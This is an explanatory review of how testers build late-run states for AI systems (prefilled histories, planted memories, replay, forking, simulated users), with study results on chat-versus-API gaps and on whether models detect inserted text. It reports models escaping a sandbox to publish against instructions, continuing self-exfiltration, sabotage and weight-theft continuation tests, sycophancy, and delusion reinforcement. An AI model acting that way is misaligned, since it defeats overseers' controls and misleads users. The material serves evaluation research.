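# Prefilled Histories, Synthetic Memories and Simulated Users in Testing AI Systems for Long-Run Behavior

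## Long-run states and the cheap ways to reach them

Long-run testing examines how an AI system behaves after extended use, such as days of unattended work or a thousand messages with the same person. These systems run on a language model, a program that reads text and produces a continuation of it. Companies and individuals now leave them working for weeks, and a test of the same length could easily end after the developer had replaced the model. Testers therefore build the late stage of a run directly. They write a long conversation and give it to the model as though it had happened, plant notes in the system's memory, restore a saved copy of an earlier run, or have a second model play the user. These shortcuts make long-run testing practical, but it is harder to establish whether a system behaves the same way in a constructed state as in one it reached through use.

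### From the first minute to the third week

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has let coding agents work on single projects for weeks. (An agent is a language model inside software that carries out the model's commands and returns the results to it.) One project converted Cursor's own code from Solid to React, two libraries for building user interfaces. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that this took more than three weeks and involved 266,000 additions and 193,000 deletions.

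At the start of such a job the model has little to read. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the opening text contains general instructions, definitions of the available tools, a note on permissions, the working directory and the user's request. The software that assembles this text, runs the model's tools and stores its memory is called the harness. When the model responds with a command, the harness runs it, adds the command and its output to the end of the text, and sends the whole text back. This repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead. Each version of the text therefore begins with an exact copy of the previous one.

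This growth stops at the maximum size of the model's context window, the text the model reads before producing its next output. The window is measured in tokens, short fragments of text that each correspond to a number in the model's vocabulary. Anthropic's *Context windows*, part of the developer documentation for its Claude models, gives the maximum as one million tokens for recent models and 200,000 for the others. As a run nears the limit, the harness can replace the long context with a shorter summary so that the work can continue, which is called compaction. It can also clear the window and start a fresh agent with handoff notes, a design that Anthropic describes in a post on building applications over many hours. Lin writes that Cursor's agents still need "periodic fresh starts" because they drift and develop tunnel vision. By the third week, then, the context window may contain none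 of the text from the first day.

A memory store holds notes or records that the harness keeps outside the context window and reads back in later sessions. Anthropic's *Long-Running Claude for Scientific Research* (2026) uses a progress file that lists the current status, finished tasks, known limitations, and failed approaches with the reasons they failed. If the failed approaches aren't recorded, later sessions try them again. Without a good record, agents can also lose track of the state of the whole project. Several early attempts failed this way when Anthropic set dozens of agents to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The attempt that succeeded took 11 days and relied on a shared map of the theorems still to prove.

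People change an agent's environment between sessions too. Holloran (2026), in *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months*, describes a small computer that starts a coding session five times a day on eight of his code repositories. He reviews and merges the proposed changes, and the next session starts from whatever he has left. Time also passes, and facts become known on particular dates. In an example from *GroundEval* (2026), a paper on testing agents that keep state, a customer first appears on March 12 in a report of accounts at risk of leaving. An agent with the full record can easily answer wrongly when asked whether an employee could have known of the risk on March 5.

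A chat that has reached 1,000 messages is in a different state from when it began. The earliest messages may survive only in a summary, stored notes about the user may shape every reply, and the user may have changed jobs or their opinion of the assistant. The long-run state of a system is everything that shapes its next action after long use: the conversation so far, memory, files and outside conditions. It is an accumulated state if the system reached it by actually running that long in use, and a constructed state if a tester wrote, assembled, replayed or restored it.

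### Why short tests miss some failures

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that when some of its staff got access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods, they saw unwanted behavior that the company's existing evaluations had not captured. In one internal exercise, the model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, but the public benchmark it was working on asked for submissions on GitHub. Where earlier models had given up, this one spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox that should have blocked outside access, then published on GitHub. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the incidents, and concluded that an evaluation should reflect the length of real runs.

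Some of this is simply exposure, since a long run has more steps at which something can go wrong. Suppose that an agent takes a harmful action with probability p at each step, independently of the other steps. The chance of at least one such action in n steps is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in 10,000, the action occurs in about 1% of 100-step tests and about 63% of 10,000-step deployments. The agent is the same in both, so a tester could learn as much from a hundred short runs as from one long one.

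Length can also change p itself. OpenAI reported that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long rollouts (complete runs of a model or agent from a given starting state), and Anthropic warns in its documentation that accuracy and recall degrade as the context window fills. Short runs from a fresh start may never show this sort of failure, however many the tester does, because none of them reaches the state in which it occurs. Constructed states are most useful for finding such failures.

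### Five ways to reach a late state

A tester can simply write the history. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide to the interface programs use to reach Claude, explains that the interface is stateless, so the caller normally sends the entire conversation with every request. The earlier replies need not have come from Claude. To see how the model replies to message 1,001, a tester writes both sides of the first 1,000 messages and sends everything at once. Those messages form the prefix, the part of a conversation or agent run that the tester holds fixed before the model under test continues it. A turn is one side's contribution, which for an agent may include hundreds of commands before it hands control back. Prefill is text in the model's own turns that the model did not produce in that run. In Anthropic's example, the caller asks for the Latin word for ant, offers three options,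 and supplies the opening words of the reply, "The answer is (". Claude then returns the letter C. A prefix is off-policy if it contains outputs that the model under test did not write and might not have written. "Policy" is the technical word for the way a model maps what it reads to what it produces.

In replay, the tester instead takes the history from records, cutting off a recorded conversation and having a new model continue it. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents a version of this method for previewing how a candidate model may behave after release. Agents are harder to replay than chats because the tester must also rebuild the files and services the agent was using. When OpenAI tested the safeguards it had added for its long-running model, it replayed internal environments in which the model had misbehaved. It cautioned that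 the reconstruction was imperfect and that a new run could differ by chance alone.

A tester can write entries directly into a memory store instead of running the conversation that would have produced them. In a lesson for users, Anthropic describes a person who states a preference on Tuesday, which the assistant writes down. On Thursday, in a new conversation, the software inserts the note into the context before the person's first message. A tester can put the note in the store and run only the Thursday conversation. The same method works with an agent's progress file. A tester might add an entry recording that one numerical method failed, then watch whether the agent tries that method anyway.

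Forking starts from an actual test run. The tester saves a snapshot of the agent's context, files, processes and tool state, and starts several separate continuations from it. In *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026), the software saves the conversation, the agent's state, the tools' state, the simulated customer's context and the random seed before every user turn. It can reload any of these points, change only the user's next reply and let the agent continue to the end. *Business Arena* (2026) applies the idea to a simulated marketplace in which an agent runs a business for thirty days. Each branch must restore the marketplace, the agent's workspace and the exact text the model would have read next, and logs and workspace files are not enough to rebuild the harness exactly.

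The last method runs through the whole course of use, but faster. A simulated user is a language model instructed to play the person talking to the system under test. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of τ-bench, in which one model plays a customer of a shop or an airline while the agent handles the request. In its successor, τ²-bench, the simulated customer can also act on the environment it shares with the agent. At ten seconds a message, 1,000 messages take less than three hours, whereas a person might need months. A convincing simulated user would also change over those months. Gong, Yin and colleagues (2026) try to model this in *E2Sim*, where simulated people's goals and activities evolve and the delayed outcomes of their earlier actions affect what they do later.

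### What a method saves and what it changes

The choice among these methods depends on what each one saves and how far its states differ from accumulated ones. A method may save elapsed time, tokens, human effort or risk to real people, but saving one does not guarantee saving the others. In a chat of 1,000 messages at 200 tokens each, a model that produces its 500 replies one after another, with the whole history sent every time, reads about 50 million tokens. A tester who writes the history sends 200,000 tokens once. (Providers reduce the computation in the first case by reusing work on an unchanged prefix, which also reduces the computation needed for forks.) A simulated user saves no tokens, since a second model is also generating text, but nobody has to spend months chatting, and no person in distress has to confide in an untested system. Replay spares the tester from inventing a history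 but requires records, which usually only the developer has. OpenAI acknowledges on its alignment blog that laboratories generally cannot share private conversations with outside researchers.

The second question is fidelity, or how closely constructed states match accumulated ones, and each method has its own weak point. A tester can't write some parts of an accumulated state. Recent Claude models keep their earlier reasoning in the context by default, and Anthropic's interface checks cryptographic signatures on that reasoning, so a tester can invent the old replies but not the signed reasoning that would have accompanied them. Codex's compaction similarly leaves an encrypted item in the context. With seeded memory, a planted note doesn't show whether the agent would have written it, or would have used those words. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, points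 out a similar limit in question-answering tests over stored histories, which evaluate the state after the fact. A snapshot may preserve the agent's past perfectly and still have the wrong date when the tester resumes it a month later. Simulated users may not behave like real people, a validity problem that *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) raises about human stand-ins in general.

*Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) contains a definition that makes the gap easier to see. It divides a long task into stages and starts the agent at each stage from a declared checkpoint, I, which fixes the environment, the visible history, the information already revealed and the remaining budget. The agent's chance of passing stage i is then

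qᵢ = Pr(stage i succeeds | all earlier stages succeeded, I).

The product of the qᵢ is a safe estimate of the agent's chance of completing the whole task only if the declared checkpoints behave like the states the agent reaches by itself. An agent that reaches stage five after two wrong turns and a hasty repair has a messier context than the checkpoint gives it, and perhaps a smaller remaining budget.

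Constructed states can also give misleading results if they look artificial. An odd history or an implausible customer may lead a model to recognize that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and the model may behave differently for that reason alone. This is part of OpenAI's argument for using real conversations.

Cheaper ways of reaching a long-run state often reproduce it less faithfully, but not always. If a model's next output depends only on the text in its context window, and the tester reproduces that text exactly, then a constructed history costing a few cents is as good as the original. Conversely, an exact snapshot of a run reproduces an unrealistic state if the simulated user in that run was unconvincing.

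### What different kinds of evidence can establish

A theoretical argument can prove that two states must lead to the same behavior, given its assumptions, but researchers still have to check whether a real system meets those assumptions. This takes a controlled experiment that changes one ingredient, such as who wrote the earlier replies, and keeps the rest the same. Such an experiment can show that the ingredient matters for the models and lengths tested, but it gives weaker support for the claim that the ingredient never matters, particularly for newer models. Measurements of time, storage and tokens show how much a method saves, but not how faithfully it reproduces a real long-run state.

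The natural way to check simulated users is to compare them with real people, though the results apply only to the people and tasks sampled. A case report, such as OpenAI's account of its long-running model, shows that a failure can happen in use but not how often, because nobody counted the comparable runs in which nothing went wrong. Developers can forecast rates by replaying deployment records. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* explains that they can check such a forecast unusually directly, by measuring the same behavior in the same way after release. The forecast still depends on future users resembling past ones.

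Statistical comparison tests whether some procedure can tell constructed states from real ones. The procedure is often a language-model grader, which labels outputs according to a written rubric. If the grader reliably separates the two sets, the states differ, though perhaps in a way that doesn't affect the behavior under test. If it can't, the states may be alike, or the grader may have missed the difference.

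## When a constructed history is equivalent to an accumulated one

A tester who pastes in 1,000 messages and a person who exchanges the same messages over a year can leave a model in exactly the same state. This is because a deployed language model does not normally learn from its conversations. Its weights, the numbers that training sets, stay frozen until the developer releases new ones. At each step the model reads the context and computes a probability for every possible next token. The software then picks a token according to settings such as the temperature, which controls how often it chooses unlikely ones. The next output is therefore a draw from

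P(output | context, weights, settings).

In this expression, the past affects the next output only through the context. If two histories produce identical contexts, and the weights and settings match, the distribution of next outputs is the same, regardless of who wrote the earlier replies or how long they took. Stateless APIs (application programming interfaces, through which programs send text to a model), such as Anthropic's, work this way in practice.

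The guarantee concerns the distribution of replies, so two individual replies can still differ. It also extends beyond the next reply, because the harness adds each user message or tool result to the context and the argument applies again. The whole continuation then has the same distribution, provided that users and tools respond the same way in both cases. For an agent, this condition covers files, services and the date, which can differ even when the text matches.

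### From a late state to a failure rate

Testers usually want to know how often a system will fail in use. That rate is a sum over contexts c:

failure rate = Σ P_deploy(c) × P(fail | c).

Here P_deploy(c) is the share of the system's outputs in deployment that start from context c, and P(fail | c) is the probability that an output from that context is a failure. A constructed test estimates only P(fail | c), and only for the contexts the tester built. To estimate the failure rate in deployment, the tester also needs realistic frequencies for the contexts, and each context must contain everything the deployed model would read at that point.

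Suppose chats of 1,000 messages come in two kinds. In 98% of them, the conversation has been ordinary, and the next reply is harmful with probability 0.1%. In the other 2%, the assistant has agreed with a user's false belief in each of its last ten replies, and the next reply is harmful with probability 20%. The rate of harmful replies in deployment is then 0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.20, or about 0.5%, and about four fifths of them come from the rare kind of chat.

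If 98% of real histories are ordinary and lead to failure 0.1% of the time, and the other 2% are of a rare kind that leads to failure about 20% of the time, the true failure rate is about 0.5%. A tester who writes 500 histories of each kind will see failures in about 10% of them, which is twenty times the true rate. Weighting the results 98 to 2 corrects this, but only if the tester knows those shares. A tester who writes only ordinary histories will see failures in about 0.1% of them, and weighting can't correct this because the test didn't measure the rare kind.

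Leaving something out of the context causes a different error. Suppose the deployed assistant also reads a stored note saying that the user dislikes being contradicted, but the tester omits it, so the rare chats fail 5% of the time in testing instead of 20%. Even with perfect weights, the estimate falls to 0.2%, and running more tests makes the tester more confident in that estimate without correcting it.

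The sum runs over exact texts, and no two 1,000-message chats are identical, so in practice testers have to group contexts into kinds. They then assume that the system fails about as often on the few histories they wrote for each kind as on the many that users produce. If the tester's examples of an agreeable assistant are all more blatant than real ones, the estimate for that kind will be wrong. Someone who only wants to know whether a system can fail in a given state needs a complete context but no frequencies.

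### Replies the model would not have written

The model under test also affects P_deploy(c), because it writes half of every chat. For a model M, the probability of reaching a particular history is a product over its turns:

P_M(c) = Π P(user message | history so far) × P_M(reply | history so far, user message).

In an off-policy prefix, the P_M(reply) terms are typically small. The state argument still holds because M's next output depends on the text, not on who wrote it. M may detect that the replies are unlike its own and respond differently, but it can only detect this from the text. However, the prefix may represent a state that M almost never reaches.

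In the example above, suppose the old model agrees with a user's false belief in 90% of its replies to users who have one, and a new model does so in 70%. The probability of ten agreements in a row is then 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, for the old model and 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, for the new one. If users behave the same way with both, chats with ten agreements in a row fall from 2% of the total to about 0.16%. When a tester gives both models the same ten-agreement histories, suppose both fail 20% of the time. The test then shows no improvement, even though the failure rate in deployment has dropped from 0.5% to about 0.13%.

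Replayed records have the same weakness. Conversations recorded with an old model contain too many of the states the new model avoids and none of the states only the new model reaches.

An off-policy prefix is sometimes the realistic one. In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI announced that it might route users in sensitive situations from GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5 (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Spirals of Delusion*). If that happens partway through a chat, GPT-5 continues from replies that GPT-4o wrote. The same happens when a person reopens an old conversation after a model update.

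### What a transcript leaves out

A transcript of the user's and assistant's messages usually omits some of what the model read. Chat products place a system prompt before the conversation, with instructions that users don't normally see. Developers can also add instructions later. For example, Anthropic's recent models accept system messages mid-conversation, with the same authority as the opening ones. A saved chat also may not show which stored memories the model read.

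A constructed history may also lack the model's earlier reasoning. A developer who saved the full responses from Anthropic's API can send the signed reasoning back unchanged, but a tester with only the visible conversation can't. The omission doesn't matter if the product discards old reasoning, but an outsider may not know whether it does.

A constructed history can include too much if the product summarizes older messages. If the product compacted a chat at message 600, then at message 1,001 the model reads a summary and the last 400 messages. Sending the model all 1,000 original messages creates a context it would never have seen in use. Rerunning tool calls can also change the history, since a web search repeated months later may return different pages.

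The weights can differ even when the model's name is the same. A provider may route some requests to another model, or store the weights at lower numerical precision to save computation. Some names are also designed to refer to whichever version is current. OpenAI wrote in its documentation that gpt-5-chat-latest "points to the GPT-5 snapshot currently used in ChatGPT", so the model could change without the tester changing anything.

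Settings can change without an error message. If a request to Claude 4.5 or an earlier model turns on reasoning and also supplies the opening words of the reply, Anthropic's API accepts it but leaves reasoning off. A tester who wanted to see how a reasoning model continues a compromising first sentence would be testing it without reasoning. For later models, the API rejects requests that end with a partly written reply.

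Replies can still vary when everything matches. Computers round the results of arithmetic, and on a shared server the rounding can depend on which other requests the server is processing. Even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most likely token, a tiny difference can decide a near tie and change the rest of the reply. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, put the same questions to four models three times at temperature zero. Pairs of runs agreed on whether the answer was correct in 97.8% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the question set. Rounding probably explains some of the disagreement, though other causes on the provider's side are possible. Rounding should add noise to a comparison of constructed and accumulated states without favoring either, unless the provider runs the two on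 different systems.

### Chat products against the API

Outsiders can't inspect most of these layers, but they can measure their combined effect by sending the same messages to a chat product and to the API version that the provider names as its equivalent. If the API request contains everything that affects the results, they should differ only by chance.

Kirgis and colleagues did this with conversations about conspiracies, mania and pseudoscience. Kimi K2, an open model, played a trusting and suggestible user. The researchers ran each of 14 opening messages on two OpenAI models through two channels, which made 56 conversations of 20 turns each. For the ChatGPT website, research assistants copied the messages by hand, using temporary chats so that one conversation could not influence the next. Two people graded every reply for eight behaviors, rating each instance's strength from 1 to 3.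 The table shows the average strength per turn, with standard errors in parentheses.

| System | All negative behaviors | All positive behaviors | Reinforcing delusions | Referring the user to help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, API | 12.70 (1.48) | 0.29 (0.07) | 6.59 (0.84) | 0.02 (0.01) |
| GPT-4o, ChatGPT | 7.40 (1.33) | 2.39 (0.72) | 3.57 (0.71) | 0.81 (0.37) |
| GPT-5, API | 1.95 (0.65) | 5.05 (0.80) | 1.02 (0.40) | 1.50 (0.44) |
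| GPT-5, ChatGPT | 2.26 (0.42) | 3.22 (0.66) | 1.06 (0.25) | 0.85 (0.27) |

GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API. Its score for referring users to help was 40 times higher on the website, but the exact ratio is unreliable. The API score of 0.02 over 280 turns comes to about six points of strength, which could be as few as two strong referrals. The website score is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.1 to 1.5. The evidence that a gap exists is stronger, because the two graders agreed more closely about help referrals than about any other behavior. GPT-5, by contrast, referred users to help more often through the API.

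From the start, GPT-4o reinforced delusions and escalated much more through the API than on the website, but the website version had caught up by about turn 15. Hidden instructions may matter less as the conversation fills the context. The simulated user may also have pulled both versions toward the same behavior, and 14 conversations per condition are too few to settle this.

The design can't separate differences in how the systems respond from differences in the states they reach. The simulated user reacted to each reply, so after the first exchange the website and the API were working from different texts. In the formula, both P(fail | c) and the contexts had changed. Holding the conversation fixed would have solved this, but a chat window accepts only the user's messages. The study also could not test memory, which Kirgis and colleagues suspect makes delusion reinforcement worse.

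They also found that the test date mattered. When the benchmark they adapted was run on the same GPT-5 endpoint in mid-August 2025, shortly after the model's release, the model showed roughly ten times more negative than positive behavior. In early October, it showed more positive than negative behavior. GPT-4o's API scores stayed about the same between the two dates, so a change in the simulated user or the grading probably doesn't explain the difference. A history constructed from an August conversation would have copied it accurately but misrepresented how the model behaved in October.

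Wang and colleagues asked single questions to keep conversations from diverging. They sent identical prompts to the APIs and websites of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within seconds of each other, covering seven systems and nine benchmarks, with five runs of each. They switched off memory and, where they could, tools. Every system was more accurate through the API, by 1.9 to 4.6 percentage points, with an average of 3.4. Repeated runs also agreed more often through the API (96.9%) than through the websites (94.8%).

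The largest gap was in a test of sycophancy, the tendency to side with whoever is asking. The test uses posts from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, along with rewritten versions in which the poster is at fault. A model fails if it clears the poster both times. On average, the systems passed 79% of these pairs through the API and 67% on the websites. This gap matters for anyone building long emotional conversations through an API, because they often want to study agreement with the user.

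The researchers then tried to make the API behave like the websites by adding system prompts that had circulated publicly. This brought the agreement between runs close to the website level, but across the five systems with available prompts, the average accuracy gap between API and website, ignoring direction, only fell from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Some individual results got much worse. On HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, GPT 5.3 Instant scored 88% through the plain API, 91% on the website and 63% with the circulated prompt. The prompts may have been incomplete or out of date, so a tester who guesses at the hidden context can end up further from the deployed system than one who leaves it out.

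Changing the temperature and a related sampling setting had no significant effect on accuracy, and changing the amount of reasoning had a significant effect in only one of eight comparisons. However, the researchers ran these checks on just two benchmarks, where the average gaps were about one and two points. They did not run them on the sycophancy test, where the gap was about twelve points, so these settings could still explain some of the larger differences.

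Wang and colleagues say they cannot confirm that a website and its matching API run the same version of a model, so part of the gap could come from different weights, and the rest from hidden text, routing, the servers or filters applied afterwards. Three accounts with the same provider gave similar results, which is evidence against large differences between users but does not rule out other forms of routing. According to the paper's main text, every question went into a fresh chat, but according to an appendix, 200 questions from a social-bias test ran one after another in a single session. A follow-up in fresh chats gave almost the same accuracy as the single session for both systems it covered (83.1% against 84.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 93.7% against 93.9% for GPT 5.3 Instant), so a buildup of unrelated questions probably had little effect.

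The gaps could also come from random variation, which Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) tested in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*. They put 401 questions to GPT-5.3 Instant, three times each, through the API and the ChatGPT website, with web search on and off. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test about safety, with search off, answers differed 4.3% of the time between two API runs, 8.2% between two website runs, and 10.3% between an API run and a website run. The pattern held on both of their benchmarks and with search on, so chance alone does not explain the difference between the two channels.

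Search also changed which channel did better. On SafetyBench, the API outscored the website 88.5% to 85.9% without search, but the website outscored the API 84.4% to 80.6% with it. A tester who used the gap measured without search to correct results with search would have moved the estimate in the wrong direction. Personality questionnaires give another reason to doubt any fixed correction. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) gave them to seven models and found lower hostility scores through the API, whereas GPT-4o had behaved worse through the API in the conversations about delusions.

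These comparisons all used exchanges of at most 20 turns, with memory off or absent, so they measure the gap between constructed and accumulated histories before summaries and stored notes could widen it much. How far a tester can close that gap depends on who runs the harness. A company that builds its own agent on an API assembles the context itself and can log every request in full. It can later resend a logged request to a fixed, dated model version, and any remaining difference comes from the provider's side. For a consumer chat product, only the provider has the logs to do this.

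## Experiments on whether models notice a fabricated history

In a continuation test, the tester writes harmful actions into a model's earlier turns, such as copying its own weights to an outside server, and checks whether the model carries on with them. This saves a lot of time, because models rarely take such actions in an ordinary test. But it only works if the model responds to the fabricated history as it would to its own. A model that recognizes the fabrication might stop in the test but carry on in a run it had really started.

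### Continuation tests

Tests that start from the beginning of a run show why testers want this shortcut. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute gave four models the role of research assistant at an AI company, with opportunities to sabotage safety research. They built on Petri, an open-source tool in which one model simulates the users and the results of commands while the model under test writes all of its own turns. A grader flagged a small share of the runs as sabotage, but people reviewed a sample of the flagged runs and found that all were false alarms. This is some evidence that the four models seldom begin to sabotage research, but it can't show what they would do if they had already begun.

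Developers have looked at that second question in their system cards, which are published reports on how they tested a model. In its 2025 card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic found that once the model believed it had begun trying to copy itself out of the company's control, it generally continued. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes a test of destructive behavior that resamples transcripts from Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

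*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of a continuation test. Four of the researchers also work at the Institute. The test used 500 synthetic transcripts of agents stealing weights, sabotaging research or accessing data without permission. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the transcripts, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether they looked realistic, and the software revised them until they passed. The researchers cut each transcript just before one of its later harmful messages and had the model under test write the next message, with the same tools available. Claude Sonnet 4 then graded whether the new message continued the misconduct and whether it acknowledged that the earlier actions were wrong.

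GPT-5.2 avoided continuing in about 94% of runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in about 92%, compared with 76% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 58% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku. Acknowledgement was rarer. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate, at about 48% of runs, and most models were below 10%. The models that stopped without acknowledgement might have been returning to the legitimate task, but a single message isn't enough to tell whether they would have resumed the misconduct a few steps later.

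Newer models generally did better. They may be more inclined to correct course, which the test is meant to measure, but they may also be better at recognizing that the earlier actions were wrong, noticing inserted text, or noticing that they are in a test. To check whether the models noticed inserted text, the researchers asked each one, after its reply, whether it had generated the earlier messages or someone had inserted them. Opus 4.5 said it had not generated them in 88% of runs.

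The 88% figure has no control. Testing whether Opus 4.5 recognized the insertions would also require asking it about serious misconduct it had really committed, and such transcripts are hard to obtain. If it disowned 80% of those too, it would be right only 54% of the time on an even mix of real and fabricated runs, compared with 50% for guessing. The question also named prefill attacks as a possibility and came after the model had replied, so the result doesn't show that suspicion influenced the reply.

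### Detection and resistance

Wang and colleagues define prefill awareness as a model's ability to distinguish its own earlier output from text that someone else inserted or edited. A model might reject a violent plan because of its content, regardless of who wrote it, so as a control they switched from misconduct to trivial preferences, which a model would have no moral reason to reject. GPT-5 wrote thousands of questions such as "Tea or coffee?", and the researchers removed duplicates, leaving 1,527. They asked each model every question in seven wordings and kept only those it answered the same way all seven times, which left 652 for Opus 4.5. Eight models had enough stable preferences and an interface that accepted prefills.

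Suppose that a model reliably prefers indie games to blockbuster games. The researchers made it appear to prefer blockbusters in three ways:

- In thinking tampering, they inserted the start of a chain of reasoning that leaned toward blockbusters and stopped mid-sentence. Where a model's interface didn't accept inserted reasoning, they put it in the visible reply, after a marker that opens a block of thinking.
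- In direct-answer tampering, they wrote about the first 25 words of the reply, again stopping mid-sentence.
- In past-round tampering, they wrote a complete earlier reply in favor of blockbusters, followed by a user message asking for one final answer.

They also ran versions in which the inserted text argued for the model's real preference.

The researchers then measured detection and resistance. A model counted as detecting an insertion if it answered "not me" when asked, without time to reason, whether any of its earlier content had been inserted. It counted as resisting if GPT-5 judged that its final answer departed from the inserted position, even if it never mentioned the insertion. To measure the false-positive rate, the researchers also asked models the detection question about their own untouched replies. The table shows how Opus 4.5 responded to text that opposed its preference.

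| Type of tampering | Detected | Detected, but followed the inserted position | Resisted without detecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Direct answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Past round | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Opus 4.5 rarely detected inserted text, but it never mistook its own unaltered replies for inserted text. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on inserted text and on its own text, was between 55% and 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. Four of the eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, detected almost nothing.

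The last two columns show that neither measurement can substitute for the other. With direct-answer tampering, Opus 4.5 often identified the opening as foreign and still went along with it. With past-round tampering it seldom did that, but in 28% of cases it changed its answer and then claimed the earlier reply as its own. In one case it switched from a manicured lawn to a wildflower garden and explained that its first answer had leaned toward "what's conventionally valued". Across all models and conditions, detection and resistance were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.08).

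The detection rates also depended heavily on the question. When Opus 4.5 could reason before answering, it detected about 95% of thinking tampering. Its balanced accuracy there was 96%, so it mistook at most about 8% of its own replies for tampered ones. Either reasoning or a detailed description of how prefill attacks work raised its accuracy on past-round tampering from near chance to around 70%. When the question didn't mention prefill attacks, accuracy fell below the original level in every condition. The 9–35% range is therefore closer to a lower bound than an upper bound on the model's ability.

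### Style, content and what they affect

Inserted text can seem foreign because of its style or its content. To separate the two effects, Wang and colleagues had other models rewrite the inserted text in their own style while keeping the argument the same. Foreign style multiplied the odds of detection by between 5 and 23 for the three Claude models but did not affect detection by Gemini 3 Flash. Resistance depended on content, and style had essentially no overall effect on it. Text opposing the model's preference multiplied the odds of resistance by between 6.5 and 32, depending on the model.

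It matters for continuation tests whether models stop because of a prefilled history's style or its content. A model that drifted into misconduct by itself would have written the history in its own style, but the objectionable content would still be there. If models stop because of the content, they should also stop in the real case, and the test is informative. The preference results suggest that style mostly changes what a model says about authorship and has little effect on what it does next.

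Other results are less reassuring. A system prompt warning Opus 4.5 that some of its earlier content might be inserted raised resistance by 17 to 45 percentage points, so believing that a history may be fabricated can change behavior. In the past-round setup, the warning also made the model abandon its own unaltered answer 12% of the time, up from 1%. Trivial preferences are also a weak guide to serious misconduct. On 331 questions about ethics and power-seeking, Opus 4.5's resistance to tampering with its thinking rose from 49% to 87%, while its balanced accuracy at detecting tampering fell from 67% to 53%. When it objected, it blamed the question or called its previous answer a mistake, and almost never said that someone else had written it.

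That is hard to reconcile with the 88% from the continuation test, where Opus 4.5 readily disowned harmful content. The tests differ in their questions, length and authors. Gemini wrote the misconduct transcripts, and Claude models seem to be best at detecting foreign style. Without a control, it is impossible to tell how much of the 88% came from style and how much from an unwillingness to claim the actions.

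### False clues in realistic transcripts

Controls are easier to get for ordinary work, because a model's own transcripts are plentiful. Wang and colleagues had six models fix bugs from SWE-bench (a benchmark of real software bugs), do other agent tasks and hold everyday chats, then asked each model which transcripts were its own. When they questioned a Claude model, they left out transcripts from other Claude models so that it did not have to distinguish itself from nearly identical models.

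No model was consistently good at noticing a fabricated history. With one wording of the question, Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 80% on the software tasks and 52% on the chats, while GPT-5.2 had 41% and 74%. Asking Opus 4.5 to reason first, which had helped it a lot on the preference questions, cut its accuracy on the software tasks to 52%. When the question didn't mention insertion, almost every model was near chance.

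Some of the correct answers also had little to do with recognizing authorship. Gemini and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim a software run as their own if it had succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5, writing, "I remember the whole thinking process." A model that claims successes and disowns failures will be right about other models' failures and wrong about its own, so its score depends on how many runs of each kind the test includes. Claude Opus 4.6 instead answered "not me" to nearly everything on the software tasks, including most of its own successful runs, so it would appear to be excellent at detection in a test containing only fabricated histories.

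Another false clue came from the testing software. Inspect, the Institute's evaluation framework, stores an identifier with each message that GPT-5.2 produces. When the researchers saved these transcripts and loaded them for another model, Inspect added the identifier to the end of the message as a hidden tag of random-looking characters. The tag appeared in the raw request sent to the model but not in the transcript viewer. Opus 4.5 could read it, and in one case its stated reason for answering "not me" was that it wouldn't insert hidden tracking data into its replies. Removing the tags changed its attribution rate by 24 percentage points on the chats. On the software tasks, the rate moved about 9 points in the opposite direction, though with only 47 runs per condition that could be chance.

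The thinking tampering in the preference test may have a similar flaw. In that condition, 97% of Opus 4.5's explanations for why it thought a reply had been tampered with cited an odd structure, mostly the visible thinking marker, which it rarely writes in answer to casual questions. Models' explanations aren't always the causes of their answers, but the marker is an obvious candidate. The 95% detection rate may therefore be due more to how the researchers inserted the reasoning than to its content.

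To remove differences between transcripts, Wang and colleagues also gave 14 models the same 198 public conversations, with one assistant reply either left alone or replaced by another model's. The models rated how likely it was that the reply had been inserted. Opus 4.6 rated a replaced reply higher than an original one about 80% of the time. GPT-4.1 Mini did so 34% of the time, so it tended to find the originals more suspicious. The tested models hadn't written the original conversations, so the experiment tests whether a model notices a change of author, not whether it recognizes its own writing.

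In a separate part of the experiment, the models just continued the conversation. Every model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of replies, even though some could detect it when asked. A tester who looks for suspicion in the replies would therefore miss most of it. The low rate could also mean that models seldom consider who wrote the text unless someone raises the question, in which case inserted text would distort ordinary continuations less than the detection rates suggest.

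### Recognition without an explicit report

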